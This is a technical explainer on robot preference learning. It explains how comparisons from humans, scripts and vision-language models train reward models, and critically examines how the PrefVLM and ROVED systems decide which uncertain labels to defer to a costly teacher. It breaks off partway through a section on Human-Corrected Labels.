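# Deferring uncertain robot feedback queries from vision-language models to humans

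## How robots learn from comparisons, and who labels them

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot from judgments about which of two behaviors is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to collect more reward. Someone has to write the reward formula, which for many tasks is hard to write or easy to satisfy with unintended behavior. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a benchmark's hand-written reward, and the walker got top scores while walking on one leg. It learned to use both legs when 200 human comparisons of short clips replaced the formula.

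Human labeling is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, to make the comparisons. VLMs are cheaper than human labelers, but they make mistakes. Hybrid schemes keep the model's judgment where it looks reliable and ask a person about the rest. Their success depends on identifying which of the model's judgments are likely to be wrong before anyone knows the right answer.

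### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to deep learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them, in which case the pair was discarded. A neural network, the reward model, learned from these answers to score any moment of behavior. This made the approach practical because the contractors judged less than 1% of the robot's experience and the reward model scored the rest.

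PEBBLE, the algorithm of Lee, Smith and Abbeel, is the base on which several later schemes build. It runs as follows.

1. The robot explores for a while with no labels at all. The program rewards it for reaching states far from those it has already visited, because a robot that only twitches at random gives a teacher nothing to choose between.
2. The program draws pairs of segments, short stretches of behavior, from the stored record of what the robot has done.
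3. A teacher labels each pair: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie.
4. The program fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
5. The program rescores the whole stored record with the new reward model and trains the policy on it. The robot acts again, and the loop returns to step 2.

The rescoring in step 5 matters because PEBBLE reuses old experience many times. Without rescoring, that experience would still carry rewards from earlier, worse versions of the reward model. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a simulated four-legged robot, adding rescoring improved performance a good deal.

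Choosing which pairs to draw in step 2 is separate from choosing who labels them. PEBBLE can draw pairs at random or favor those that the reward model cannot order with confidence. Favoring uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged robot but made little difference on simpler ones, and Christiano and colleagues found that a similar rule worsened results on some tasks. It is also awkward for a hybrid scheme, because pairs that the reward model cannot order often show two similar behaviors, and these are hard for an automatic teacher to label too.

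### From a comparison to a score

A label says only which segment won. To get from there to a score for each moment, the reward model needs an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the reward model's scores added up over segments $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$. The probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma_1$ is then

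$$P[\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_0] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A single score therefore means little. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) add that such scores rank only items similar to those the model compared in training.

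Training then adjusts the network so that its predicted probabilities fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. With $y_0 = 1, y_1 = 0$ when the teacher chose $\sigma_0$, the reverse when the teacher chose $\sigma_1$, and one half each for a tie, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\big(\, y_0 \ln P[\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1] + y_1 \ln P[\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_0] \,\big)$$

and the program averages it over all labeled pairs.

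For example, a robot might try to open a drawer in two segments of three steps each. If the reward model scores the steps of $\sigma_0$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, a total of 1.0, and those of $\sigma_1$ at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, a total of 2.0, then $P[\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_0] = 7.39 / (2.72 + 7.39) = 0.73$. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the teacher also prefers $\sigma_1$, and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if the teacher prefers $\sigma_0$. The strength of the correction equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the teacher's choice, so the agreeing label widens the gap between the totals with a strength of 0.27 and the disagreeing label narrows it with a strength of 0.73. If $\sigma_1$ is really better, a mistaken label therefore pushes the gap in the wrong direction about 2.7 times as strongly as a correct label would push it in the right direction.

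Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. No predicted probability can then fall below 0.05, so the loss from any one label is at most about 3.

Two works that matter for deferral print the loss incorrectly. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, which introduces the PrefVLM system, leave out the logarithm, and so does the 2026 paper on its successor ROVED, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*. Both call the formula a cross-entropy loss and both build on PEBBLE, which prints it correctly, so this is almost certainly a slip on the page. Anyone who coded the printed version would get different behavior. Suppose the reward model puts the wrong segment ahead by 6 points. With the logarithm, the correction has a strength of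 nearly 1. Without it, the strength is about 0.0025, and training all but ignores the pair on which the model is most wrong. (With many bad labels about, that might even be an advantage, but it would be another method.)

### Three automatic teachers

The simplest substitute for a person is a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the simulator's true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger total. Researchers like it because it answers at once and because they can also use the true reward to measure how well the trained robot does. The "human labels" counted in this literature are often answers from such a script. PEBBLE's benchmark results come from a scripted teacher, while its human trainers were the authors themselves, who gave 50 to 200 answers for each behavior.

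Unlike a person, a script of this kind never errs. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore built scripted teachers with human failings. One flips 10% of its answers. Another is noisy, and errs most when the two clips' total rewards are close. Others put extra weight on the end of the clip, label near-equal pairs as ties, or skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good. PEBBLE and an older algorithm learned fairly well from correct labels, ties and skips, but often did poorly once some labels were wrong. On the four-legged robot, ties and skips even worked better than a full set of perfect answers. This is decent evidence that a missing label does less harm than a false one, though these scripts used the true reward to decide what to skip, and a real model would have to estimate that without it.

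An embedding model needs no access to the true reward. Such models, of which CLIP is the best known, turn an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers and score how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. To label a comparison, PrefVLM and ROVED score every frame of each segment against a task description such as "open the door", add up the scores, and prefer the segment with the higher sum. If 50 frames average 0.24 in one segment and 0.25 in the other, the sums are 12.0 and 12.5, and the second segment is preferred, even though the gap may mean little. PrefVLM prints this rule with the two labels swapped relative to its own notation; ROVED prints it correctly. PrefVLM calls the embedding model a VLM and ROVED calls it a vision-language embedding, which can cause confusion because the model cannot answer a question in words.

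Embedding models are fast. Ghosh and colleagues report that a label in ROVED takes under 0.009 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for a query to a large VLM. But the scores are coarse. When they used two embedding models made for robotics, LIV and DecisionNCE, directly as the reward with no other supervision, the robots did not reach meaningful success on their manipulation tasks.

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the use of written prompts to get comparisons from a large VLM for robot control from images. It replaces the teacher in PEBBLE's loop with a VLM, which it queries in two stages. In the first, the VLM receives two images and the goal, describes each image and compares them in free text. In the second, it receives that text and returns 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if there is no discernible difference. The method discards pairs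 labelled −1. Each segment is a single still image, so the method suits tasks in which one image shows the robot's progress.

On six of seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and straightening a rope, robots trained this way did as well as or better than robots trained on labels from the true reward. Asking the VLM to compare images worked better than asking it to rate single images from 0 to 1, and a one-stage prompt did worse than the two-stage prompt on three of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried both. The simulator made the VLM's job easier in three of the tasks by making the robot arm transparent, so that only the objects showed. The most useful result for deferral is that as the true difference in progress between two images grew, the VLM labeled more pairs correctly, mislabeled fewer and abstained (answered −1) less often. The VLM therefore tends to abstain on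 the kinds of pairs it gets wrong, but it still mislabels many of the close pairs it does answer.

Later work has kept the same basic method but varied the details. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) show the VLM three frames per segment and train the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) still has a VLM label pairs of single images inside the usual loop.

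A VLM teacher can be less accurate outside its original tasks. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested the RL-VLM-F approach on real-robot videos from six scenes, using GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, to compare final frames. It was right on 55.5% of pairs that differed in quality, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their own model, trained on comparisons drawn from a million recorded trajectories, reached 82.5%. However, that model also saw whole clips, and the scoring seems to count answers of "no difference" as misses, so the gap overstates what the robot training alone contributed. Even so, a VLM's labels for an unfamiliar robot shouldn't be trusted until someone has checked them. Specially trained models can do far better on familiar tasks. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model on simulated manipulation videos, and it agreed with scripted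 labels 93% of the time on pressing a button and 96% on closing a drawer.

### Accept, discard or defer

When a teacher is fallible, the program has three options for each label. It can train on the label, discard the pair, as RL-VLM-F does after an answer of −1, or defer by passing the pair to a more reliable teacher, usually a person. Discarding and deferring both leave the model's label unused, but deferring gets an answer from someone else.

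Most schemes decide which labels to send to a human using a routing signal, a number that should be low when the label is doubtful. The signal may be the model's stated confidence, the agreement among its repeated answers, or how well the label fits the reward model. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) sets out the basic rule for multiple-choice questions, and the same rule applies to robot feedback. The system accepts answers whose confidence is at or above a chosen threshold and hands the rest to a human. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the error rate among those. If a threshold keeps 700 labels out of 1,000 and 70 of the 700 are wrong, coverage is 70% and risk is 10%. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

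Discarding and deferring treat the other 300 pairs differently. Discarding them takes no human effort, and the B-Pref results suggest that the robot may learn almost as well without them. Luu and colleagues likewise found that leaving out pairs labeled as equal often improved the policy. But if Wang and colleagues' pattern holds, the discarded pairs are mostly close calls, and a robot that can already nearly do the task has mainly close calls left to learn from. Deferral gets labels for those pairs, but each one takes a person's time, so schemes usually limit deferral with a label budget.

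Neither option helps when the routing signal doesn't respond to a problem in the query. Liang and colleagues, in their survey of robotic reward models, tested 27 evaluators on videos, some of which lacked the camera view needed to judge the task. None of the 27 flagged the missing view. A label made from such a video would pass most thresholds and go straight into training.

### Calibration and error ranking

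A model's confidence can be trustworthy in two senses, and the difference matters in practice for deferral. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the labels it gives with confidence 0.7 are correct. Error ranking is how well the confidence scores place wrong labels ahead of right ones when the labels are sorted from least to most confident. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of when to pass text-classification cases to another model, makes the same distinction and warns that a system can do well on one test and poorly on the other.

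They can be far apart. For example, two models might label the same ten comparisons, each getting seven right and three wrong.

| | Confidence on the 7 right labels | Confidence on the 3 wrong labels | Errors found by reviewing the 3 least confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 3 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.9 on average |

Model A is badly calibrated, with an average confidence of about 0.98 but only 70% of its labels right. The labels it gives at 0.95 are all wrong. However, it is less confident in every wrong label than in any correct one, so a person with time to check three labels could correct every error by checking the least confident ones. Model B is perfectly calibrated because it gives every label a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help the person choose which three labels to check. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk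 score models* (2023) gives a more extreme example, a model whose scores all lie just above or just below one half and still separate the two groups without error.

Improving calibration does not necessarily improve deferral. A common fix rescales all confidences without changing their order, so a queue sorted by confidence still sends the same pairs to the person. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that, for image classifiers, rescaling improved calibration but not the choice of which answers to trust, whereas methods that changed the order improved both.

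Calibration still matters when the threshold is fixed in advance. A rule that accepts every label with confidence above 0.9 would accept all ten of model A's labels, including the wrong ones. To use model A safely, someone must first check a sample of its labels to find that the threshold belongs between 0.95 and 0.99. With a fixed label budget, the program sends the least confident pairs to humans until the budget runs out, so it needs only the confidence ranking, not a threshold.

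A good ranking only identifies the doubtful labels. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* treats whether sending those cases to a person improves the final decisions as a separate question. In robot comparisons it may not, because the pairs a model gets wrong are often two nearly identical attempts at the same movement, which a person may also have trouble telling apart.

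## PrefVLM and ROVED: asking a person about disputed labels

PrefVLM, from February 2025, and its successor ROVED, from March 2026, defer a comparison when two models disagree about it. An embedding model labels each pair of segments, and the reward model trained on those labels also predicts a label for each pair. If the prediction strongly contradicts the embedding model's label, the pair becomes a candidate for a more expensive teacher. Ghosh and colleagues describe this teacher as a human in the PrefVLM paper and as an oracle, which may be a person or a large VLM, in the ROVED paper.

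PrefVLM and ROVED are similar enough to treat as one system. The same five researchers wrote both papers, the equations and settings are nearly identical, and ROVED's project page lists the PrefVLM paper as the work to cite. ROVED has more experiments, while PrefVLM has more complete pseudo-code.

### One round of labeling

Both systems build on PEBBLE's training loop. The robot first takes 1,000 random steps, then explores for 5,000 steps without labels. The costly teacher labels 250 pairs for the initial training of the reward model and the embedding model. After that, ROVED repeats the following round every 3,000 robot steps.

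1. The program draws 128 pairs of 50-step segments from the stored record.
2. The embedding model scores every frame against the task description, for instance "Push and close a drawer". The label $\tilde{y}$ names the segment with the higher total score as the better one, or records a tie if the totals are equal.

3. The program adds these pairs to a store of all the pairs labeled so far and compares every label in the store with the reward model's current prediction. It accepts a label that fits the prediction tolerably well, flips a label that contradicts the prediction almost completely, and marks the pairs in between as uncertain.
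4. It picks up to 32 of the uncertain pairs at random and sends them to the costly teacher.
5. The costly teacher's answers train some extra layers on top of the embedding model.
6. The reward model trains on the accepted labels, the flipped labels and the costly teacher's answers. The rest of the loop goes on as in PEBBLE.

PrefVLM differs mainly in step 4, where it sends at most 5% of a batch to the costly teacher. ROVED sends up to 25%.

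Each run uses 30,000 labels in total. On an easy task, 1,000 of them come from the costly teacher, so the embedding model supplies 29 labels out of every 30. The costly ones also run out early. After the first 250, the remaining 750 last about 24 rounds at 32 per round, or some 72,000 robot steps, whereas collecting all 30,000 labels takes more than 230 rounds. In PrefVLM's pseudo-code, the embedding model simply carries on alone after that. (Ghosh and colleagues write in the ROVED paper that the procedure stops when either budget runs out, but a run that stopped after 24 rounds would have only about 3,000 labels, so the pseudo-code is probably the better guide.)

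The scheme leaves uncertain pairs out of training if they never reach the human teacher. They can return later, because the program re-sorts all stored pairs each time it updates the reward model. For the same reason, a label accepted in one round may be disputed in a later one. However, the pseudo-code has no step for relabeling old pairs with the improved embedding model, so labels from when that model was least accurate stay in the store, and the scheme relies on the filter to keep them out of training.

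### When a label counts as disputed

The program measures the conflict between label and prediction with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a label that names one winner, the divergence reduces to a single term:

$$D_{KL}(\tilde{y} \,\|\, P) = -\ln P[\text{label}]$$

Here $P[\text{label}]$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the embedding model's choice. The score $-\log P[\text{label}]$ is also the cross-entropy loss for the pair, so the program sorts pairs by how badly the reward model fits them.

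The upper threshold is fixed at $3 \ln 10$, about 6.91. The program flips labels that exceed it, meaning labels that the reward model gives a probability below $10^{-3}$.

The lower threshold moves during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln \rho + \alpha \rho + \beta_t \, s$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the largest loss among the pairs used in the latest update, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 3 and falls towards 1, so the filter becomes stricter over time.

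Suppose $\rho = 0.5$, $s = 0.5$ and $\beta_t$ has fallen to 1. The three terms are then 0.69, 0.25 and 0.50, and the threshold is about 1.44. Since $e^{-1.44} \approx 0.24$, the program accepts any label to which the reward model assigns a probability above about 24%.

| Reward model's probability for the embedding model's label | Divergence | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | Accepts the label |
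| 50% | 0.69 | Accepts the label |
| 30% | 1.20 | Accepts the label |
| 20% | 1.61 | Marks the pair as uncertain |
| 1% | 4.61 | Marks the pair as uncertain |
| 0.05% | 7.60 | Flips the label |

The 50% row is surprising because the program accepts the embedding model's label even though the reward model gives both segments equal probability. The program also accepts the label when the reward model gives the other segment a slightly higher probability. The pair can go to the teacher only if that probability is at least 76%.

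The same result holds for many other values. A pair at 50/50 has a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the program accepts it whenever the lower threshold exceeds 0.69. The first two terms of the threshold add up to at least 0.31 whatever the value of $\rho$, so the program accepts every 50/50 pair if $\beta_t s$ is above 0.39. For the program not to accept these pairs, the divergences must hardly vary and the worst accepted loss must also be fairly high, at roughly 0.7 or more. Acceptance is even easier early in training, when $\beta_t = 3$. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is then 2.44 and the cutoff is below 9%.

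The threshold also depends on its earlier values, because $\rho$ comes from pairs that passed earlier thresholds. If the worst accepted pair were always exactly at the threshold, then with $\beta_t s = 0.5$ the threshold would settle at 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 37%. That is stricter than 24%, but a 50/50 pair would still pass.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the uncertain pairs as those on which both models struggle to give reliable labels, and write that ROVED defers when confidence is low. In fact, the rule selects pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the embedding model's label with fairly high confidence. It ignores the embedding model's own confidence, so totals of 12.0 and 12.5 give the same label and the same divergence as totals of 12.000 and 12.001. If the embedding model barely favors one answer, the rule won't detect this unless the reward model strongly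 favors the other.

Disagreement between the two models is still a reasonable basis for querying the teacher. When they pick different winners, at least one is wrong unless the segments are tied, so a correct answer from the teacher will correct at least one of them. The answer gives the reward model a strong correction if the teacher agrees with the embedding model, and it trains the embedding model's extra layers to fix the mistake if the teacher agrees with the reward model.

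The two models also use different inputs. The embedding model takes camera images, while the reward model takes the robot's action and 39 numbers from the simulator that describe the scene. These numbers may include details that the images don't show. On a real robot, a reward model that used the same camera would miss more of the same details as the embedding model, so the two would disagree about them less often.

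Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks because the reward model learns mostly from the embedding model's labels. If the embedding model consistently misjudges a whole class of pairs in the same way, the reward model learns the mistake. Its predictions come to match the labels, the divergence falls, and the program accepts the wrong labels.

### Where the filter comes from

The thresholds and all their settings come from *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a method for learning from unreliable comparisons. RIME accepts, flips or drops each label without seeking a second opinion, whereas Ghosh and colleagues send labels that fall between the two thresholds to the costly teacher. RIME relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual wrong labels, so a wrong label should have a noticeably large loss in mid-training.

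RIME's lower threshold rests on a short proof. Suppose the reward model's loss is at most $\rho$ whenever a label is correct. It then gives the correct label a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong one. A wrong label must therefore have a divergence of at least

$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

The approximation gives the first two terms of the threshold, with $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the approximate bound is 0.943, close to the exact bound of 0.933.

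The assumption is the weak point. For the bound to separate correct labels from wrong ones, $\rho$, the largest divergence a correct label can have, must be smaller than the smallest divergence a wrong label can have. This requires $\rho$ to be below $\ln 2$. But if the loss on every correct label is below $\ln 2$, the reward model already ranks the better segment higher in every pair. The proof therefore shows only that a reward model can detect wrong labels when it already ranks every pair correctly.

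Nobody knows which labels are correct, so the program calculates $\rho$ from the pairs it has accepted, some of which may be wrong. The term $\beta_t s$ then raises the threshold above the bound, so in the worked example, wrong labels with a divergence between 0.93 and 1.44 would pass the filter even if the assumption held. The filter may still be useful, but that has to be shown by experiments.

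Those results are encouraging for the kind of mistake that RIME was built for. Cheng and colleagues used a scripted teacher and flipped some of its answers at random. On a simulated button-pressing task with 30% of the labels flipped, PEBBLE succeeded 22% of the time and RIME 80%. RIME's success rate fell to 35% without the lower threshold and to 51% without its own label flipping. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations mostly around 25 to 30 points, so the exact contribution of each part is uncertain.

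The filter also needs a decent reward model to start from. RIME gets one by training the reward model during the exploration phase to imitate the exploration bonus. On a simulated walker with 30% of the labels flipped, RIME's two thresholds without this pretraining scored 457, barely above PEBBLE's 431, while the full method scored 741. PrefVLM and ROVED get their starting reward model from the 250 costly labels at the beginning.

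Unlike random flips, however, an embedding model's mistakes can repeat, because the model gets the same camera angle and task description each time. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on mistakes that depend on the pair. In one version, they flipped the labels of the pairs that the reward model rated closest to 50/50, which the thresholds let through. On a simulated running robot with 30% wrong labels, RIME's average score was 473 with random mistakes and 182 with these. A four-legged robot also did worse, but its results varied so much that the difference could be chance. A two-legged walker did somewhat better.

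Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two methods based on it, none of which has a filter, across eight kinds of mistake. RIME was not the best method in 94% of the cases on the running robot, 63% on the walker and 56% on the four-legged robot. Only some of the eight kinds put the mistakes where the filter is weakest. Others were easier for it. On the walker, RIME scored higher at every error rate with mistakes tied to the robot's joint torques than with random ones. RIME also has no costly teacher to consult. Even so, the filter's success against random flips is a poor guide to how it will handle a real model's mistakes.

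Real models do seem to err on particular pairs. When Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, an openly available VLM, to label pairs of images from a simulated soccer task, between 30% and 46% of the labels were wrong, mostly on images that looked alike. The smallest model did equally badly on a pole-balancing task, with 46% wrong, and yet the policy learned to balance the pole. With the same share of random mistakes, it failed completely. Two similar images usually deserve similar scores, so getting them in the wrong order does little damage. Mistakes on look-alike pairs may therefore slip past the filter more easily and cost less when they do. (These were VLMs that answer in text. Embedding models could have a different pattern of errors.)

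Neither Ghosh paper reports how often the embedding model's labels were wrong, or how many wrong labels ended up in the accepted, flipped and uncertain groups. Without those figures, readers can't tell how well the divergence ranks errors, and can judge the routing only by the robots' final performance.

### Training the embedding model on the answers

Ghosh and colleagues also use the human answers to improve the labeler. They keep the original embedding model frozen and add two small trainable networks. One adjusts the list of numbers that represents the task description, and the other adjusts the list for each image. The embedding model's score is then the cosine between the two adjusted lists.

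Two training signals shape these added layers. The costly teacher's answers provide one, through the same preference loss that trains the reward model, applied here to the embedding model's summed scores. The other is an inverse-dynamics loss, which needs no labels at all. Given the images before and after a robot step, a small network $f$ has to work out which action $a_t$ the robot took:

$$\left\| f(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \right\|^2$$

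Here $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ are the adjusted lists for the two images, and the action is four numbers. To do well at this, the layers have to keep the small image changes that show how the robot moved, which a model trained on captions might ignore.

People answer queries early in training, when the robot is still clumsy, and an embedding model that has learned only from clumsy behavior may misjudge skilled behavior later. The inverse-dynamics loss helps with this problem. In both papers, the success rate without this loss rose at first and then fell. The same happened in the ROVED experiments when Ghosh and colleagues kept the embedding model fixed instead of adapting it.

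They also plotted the embedding model's scores over five expert runs of two tasks. Before adaptation, the scores followed progress poorly. Afterwards, they rose without sudden drops towards the end of the run, where the robot completes the task. The sample is small, but these scores fit the training results.

### What the experiments found

Both papers use Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tabletop tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. They mainly compare their methods with PEBBLE, which gets all its labels from the teacher rather than a vision-language model.

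For PrefVLM, Ghosh and colleagues ran five tasks with five random seeds each. With 1,000 costly labels, PrefVLM matched or beat the success rates that PEBBLE reached with 2,000. (The tasks themselves are slightly unclear. The main text lists opening a drawer, while the appendix has closing a door in its place.)

ROVED extends this to eight tasks, again with five seeds each. Its costly-label budget varies with task difficulty, and the savings over PEBBLE range from 50% to 80%. On the project page, Ghosh and colleagues give the label counts for four of the tasks.

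| Task | Costly labels, ROVED | Labels PEBBLE needed to match it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Press a button | 1,500 | 4,000 | 62.5% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |

The ROVED paper reports 63.5% for the button task, which looks like an error, and 66.6% for sweeping an object into a hole. The largest percentage saving is on a hard task that still needs 5,000 costly labels, more than PEBBLE needs for any of the other three tasks in the table.

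ROVED also did better than two other descendants of PEBBLE, SURF and MRN, with the same number of costly labels. Both try to get more out of each label. SURF has the reward model label extra pairs, and MRN uses the policy's performance to adjust the reward model. ROVED's advantage is therefore not limited to comparisons with the older PEBBLE.

Both methods need even fewer human labels when the embedding model has already adapted to a related task. PrefVLM learned to open a window starting from layers trained on closing one, and matched PEBBLE's performance with 500 human labels instead of 2,000. Transfer from closing a door to closing a drawer also worked. ROVED transferred from opening a door to opening a drawer, and matched PEBBLE with 2,500 labels instead of 25,000. Across its transfer tests, ROVED needed 75% to 90% fewer labels.

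These percentages leave out the labels used for the earlier task. If PrefVLM needed its usual 1,000 labels to learn to close the window, the two window tasks together took 1,500, compared with 4,000 for PEBBLE. That is 62.5% fewer, between the 50% reduction without transfer and the 75% reduction for the second task alone. The reduction would get closer to 75% if a robot learned many related tasks in a row.

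In another test, the costly teacher was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large VLM from 2024. Ghosh and colleagues copied the setup of RL-VLM-F, in which Wang and colleagues had a VLM label pairs of single images, but had ROVED's embedding model do part of the labeling. ROVED matched or outperformed RL-VLM-F with 10,000 Gemini queries instead of 20,000. Ghosh and colleagues ran only some of the tasks because of the cost of the queries.

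Much of the embedding model's appeal here is its speed. Ghosh and colleagues describe it as over three orders of magnitude faster than the large VLM, but their own figures, 0.009 seconds and about 5 seconds per label, make it about 550 times faster. At those speeds, producing 10,000 labels one after another takes the embedding model a minute and a half and Gemini nearly 14 hours.

### How much of the gain comes from routing

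ROVED and PrefVLM add several things to PEBBLE at once: thousands of labels from a vision-language model, a filter, an embedding model that improves with training, and a rule for choosing which pairs the teacher sees. Only the last is routing. Ghosh and colleagues ran ablations that removed parts of the system, and the results give some idea of what each part contributes.

When Ghosh and colleagues trained PEBBLE's reward model only on the embedding model's labels, the robot had no meaningful success. Adding RIME's filter, still using only those labels, brought no significant improvement. They attribute this to the reward model learning from bad labels and the filter then making the problem worse, because it checks new labels against a reward model that is already wrong. The lack of a head start could also be a cause, since RIME's filter did little for the simulated walker without one.

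Adding human labels on randomly chosen pairs made a large difference. This version did reasonably well and could even beat PEBBLE with the same number of human labels. So a good part of the advantage over PEBBLE remains when the deferred pairs are random, and that part must come from the vision-language model's labels and the adapted embedding model.

The full method did better than the random version in both papers, but that difference doesn't isolate the effect of routing either. When Ghosh and colleagues switched to random pairs, they also removed the filter, so unreliable labels from the vision-language model went into the reward model's training. The gap therefore combines the benefits of sending better-chosen pairs to the teacher and keeping bad labels out. RIME gained a lot from a filter without sending any pairs to a teacher, at least when the mistakes were random, so the filter could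 account for much of the gap.

A cleaner experiment would keep the filter in place and change only which pairs are deferred to the teacher, drawing them from the uncertain group in one version and from all stored pairs in the other. Neither paper includes this experiment.

In the full method, the first 250 teacher labels don't depend on routing because they are collected before the filter can be used. That is a quarter of the budget in a 1,000-label run, and half of it in PrefVLM's 500-label transfer runs, if those begin the same way. The program also doesn't rank the uncertain pairs, so a label that the reward model gives a 20% probability is as likely to go to the teacher as one it gives 0.2%.

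Routing probably helps, but these experiments cannot separate its effect from the filter's. The savings of 50% to 80% are for the whole system.

### Who gave the "human" labels

PrefVLM's paper refers to human feedback throughout, including in its figures and pseudo-code, but neither the main text nor the appendices describe any people. They don't include the number of participants, the instructions they had, what they saw on the screen or how often they agreed with one another. The ROVED paper names Gemini as the costly teacher in one experiment and doesn't identify the teacher in the others. The project page gives label counts but doesn't identify the labelers.

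A scripted teacher almost certainly gave the labels. Meta-World provides the true reward that such a script needs, and the main results of both RIME and PEBBLE come from scripted teachers.

The number of labels also suggests that people did not provide them. Each run needs its own labels because each robot produces its own clips. In PrefVLM's main comparison, each of the 25 combinations of task and seed takes 1,000 labels for PrefVLM and a combined 3,000 for two versions of PEBBLE, for a total of 100,000. For ROVED, the drawer-opening task alone takes 45,000 labels per seed, or 225,000 across all seeds. A research group that had paid people for that much work would surely have mentioned it.

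In the experiment where Cheng and colleagues used people, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward formula written by experts. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from these labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The experiment covered only one task and used very little data, but with an error rate of nearly 40%, the students were far from perfect teachers.

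ROVED's savings therefore apply to the case where the teacher answering deferred queries never errs. If a person's answers on disputed pairs are often wrong, each deferral helps less, and the errors affect more than individual labels because the same answers train the embedding model. PrefVLM's pseudo-code offers little protection. It stores human answers with the vision-language model's labels, so the filter examines them, but it also keeps a separate copy of every human answer and trains on that copy regardless of the filter's result.

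The Gemini experiment is somewhat reassuring, because ROVED halved the number of queries even though Gemini makes mistakes. But the target in that experiment was only to match a robot trained on Gemini's labels alone, which contain the same kinds of mistakes.

People may find disputed pairs easier to judge than the close calls that other routing signals tend to select. The reward model rates the segments in a disputed pair as clearly different, and if it is even roughly right about the size of the difference, a person should be able to see it. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly selects pairs that are both informative and easy to tell apart, so that the VLM labeling them abstains less often. It reached an average success rate of 88.9% on manipulation benchmarks, 23.3 percentage points above the comparison methods. ROVED has no such check, so it can still send a person two nearly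 identical clips if the reward model wrongly rates them as clearly different.

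## Human-Corrected Labels and PrefCLM: people correcting model judgments

PrefVLM and ROVED check an embedding model's labels against a reward model that learned mostly from those same labels. A separately trained model should provide a more independent check. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses two separately trained models to label every image. It accepts the labels when the models agree, and a person provides the correct label when they disagree.

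Human-Corrected Labels was tested only on image classification, where each image belongs to one of 10 to 200 categories. It was not tested on robots or comparisons, and this difference matters a good deal.

### Accepting labels by agreement

The two models are CLIP, which picks the category name that best matches the image, and Qwen2.5-VL, which reads a list of categories and returns the number of its choice. If CLIP's label is $\hat{y}$, Qwen's is $\tilde{y}$ and the true category is $y$, the final label $Y$ is

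$$Y = \begin{cases} \hat{y} & \text{if } \hat{y} = \tilde{y} \\ y & \text{if } \hat{y} \neq \tilde{y} \end{cases}$$

The routing signal is therefore a plain yes or no, with no threshold to set and no label budget.

| Dataset | Images | Sent to a person | Accepted labels that are correct | All labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects and animals) | 50,000 | 56% | 93.0% | 96.9% |
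| Tiny-ImageNet (mixed) | 100,000 | 64% | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 6,074 | 36% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 75,750 | 51% | 96.5% | 98.3% |
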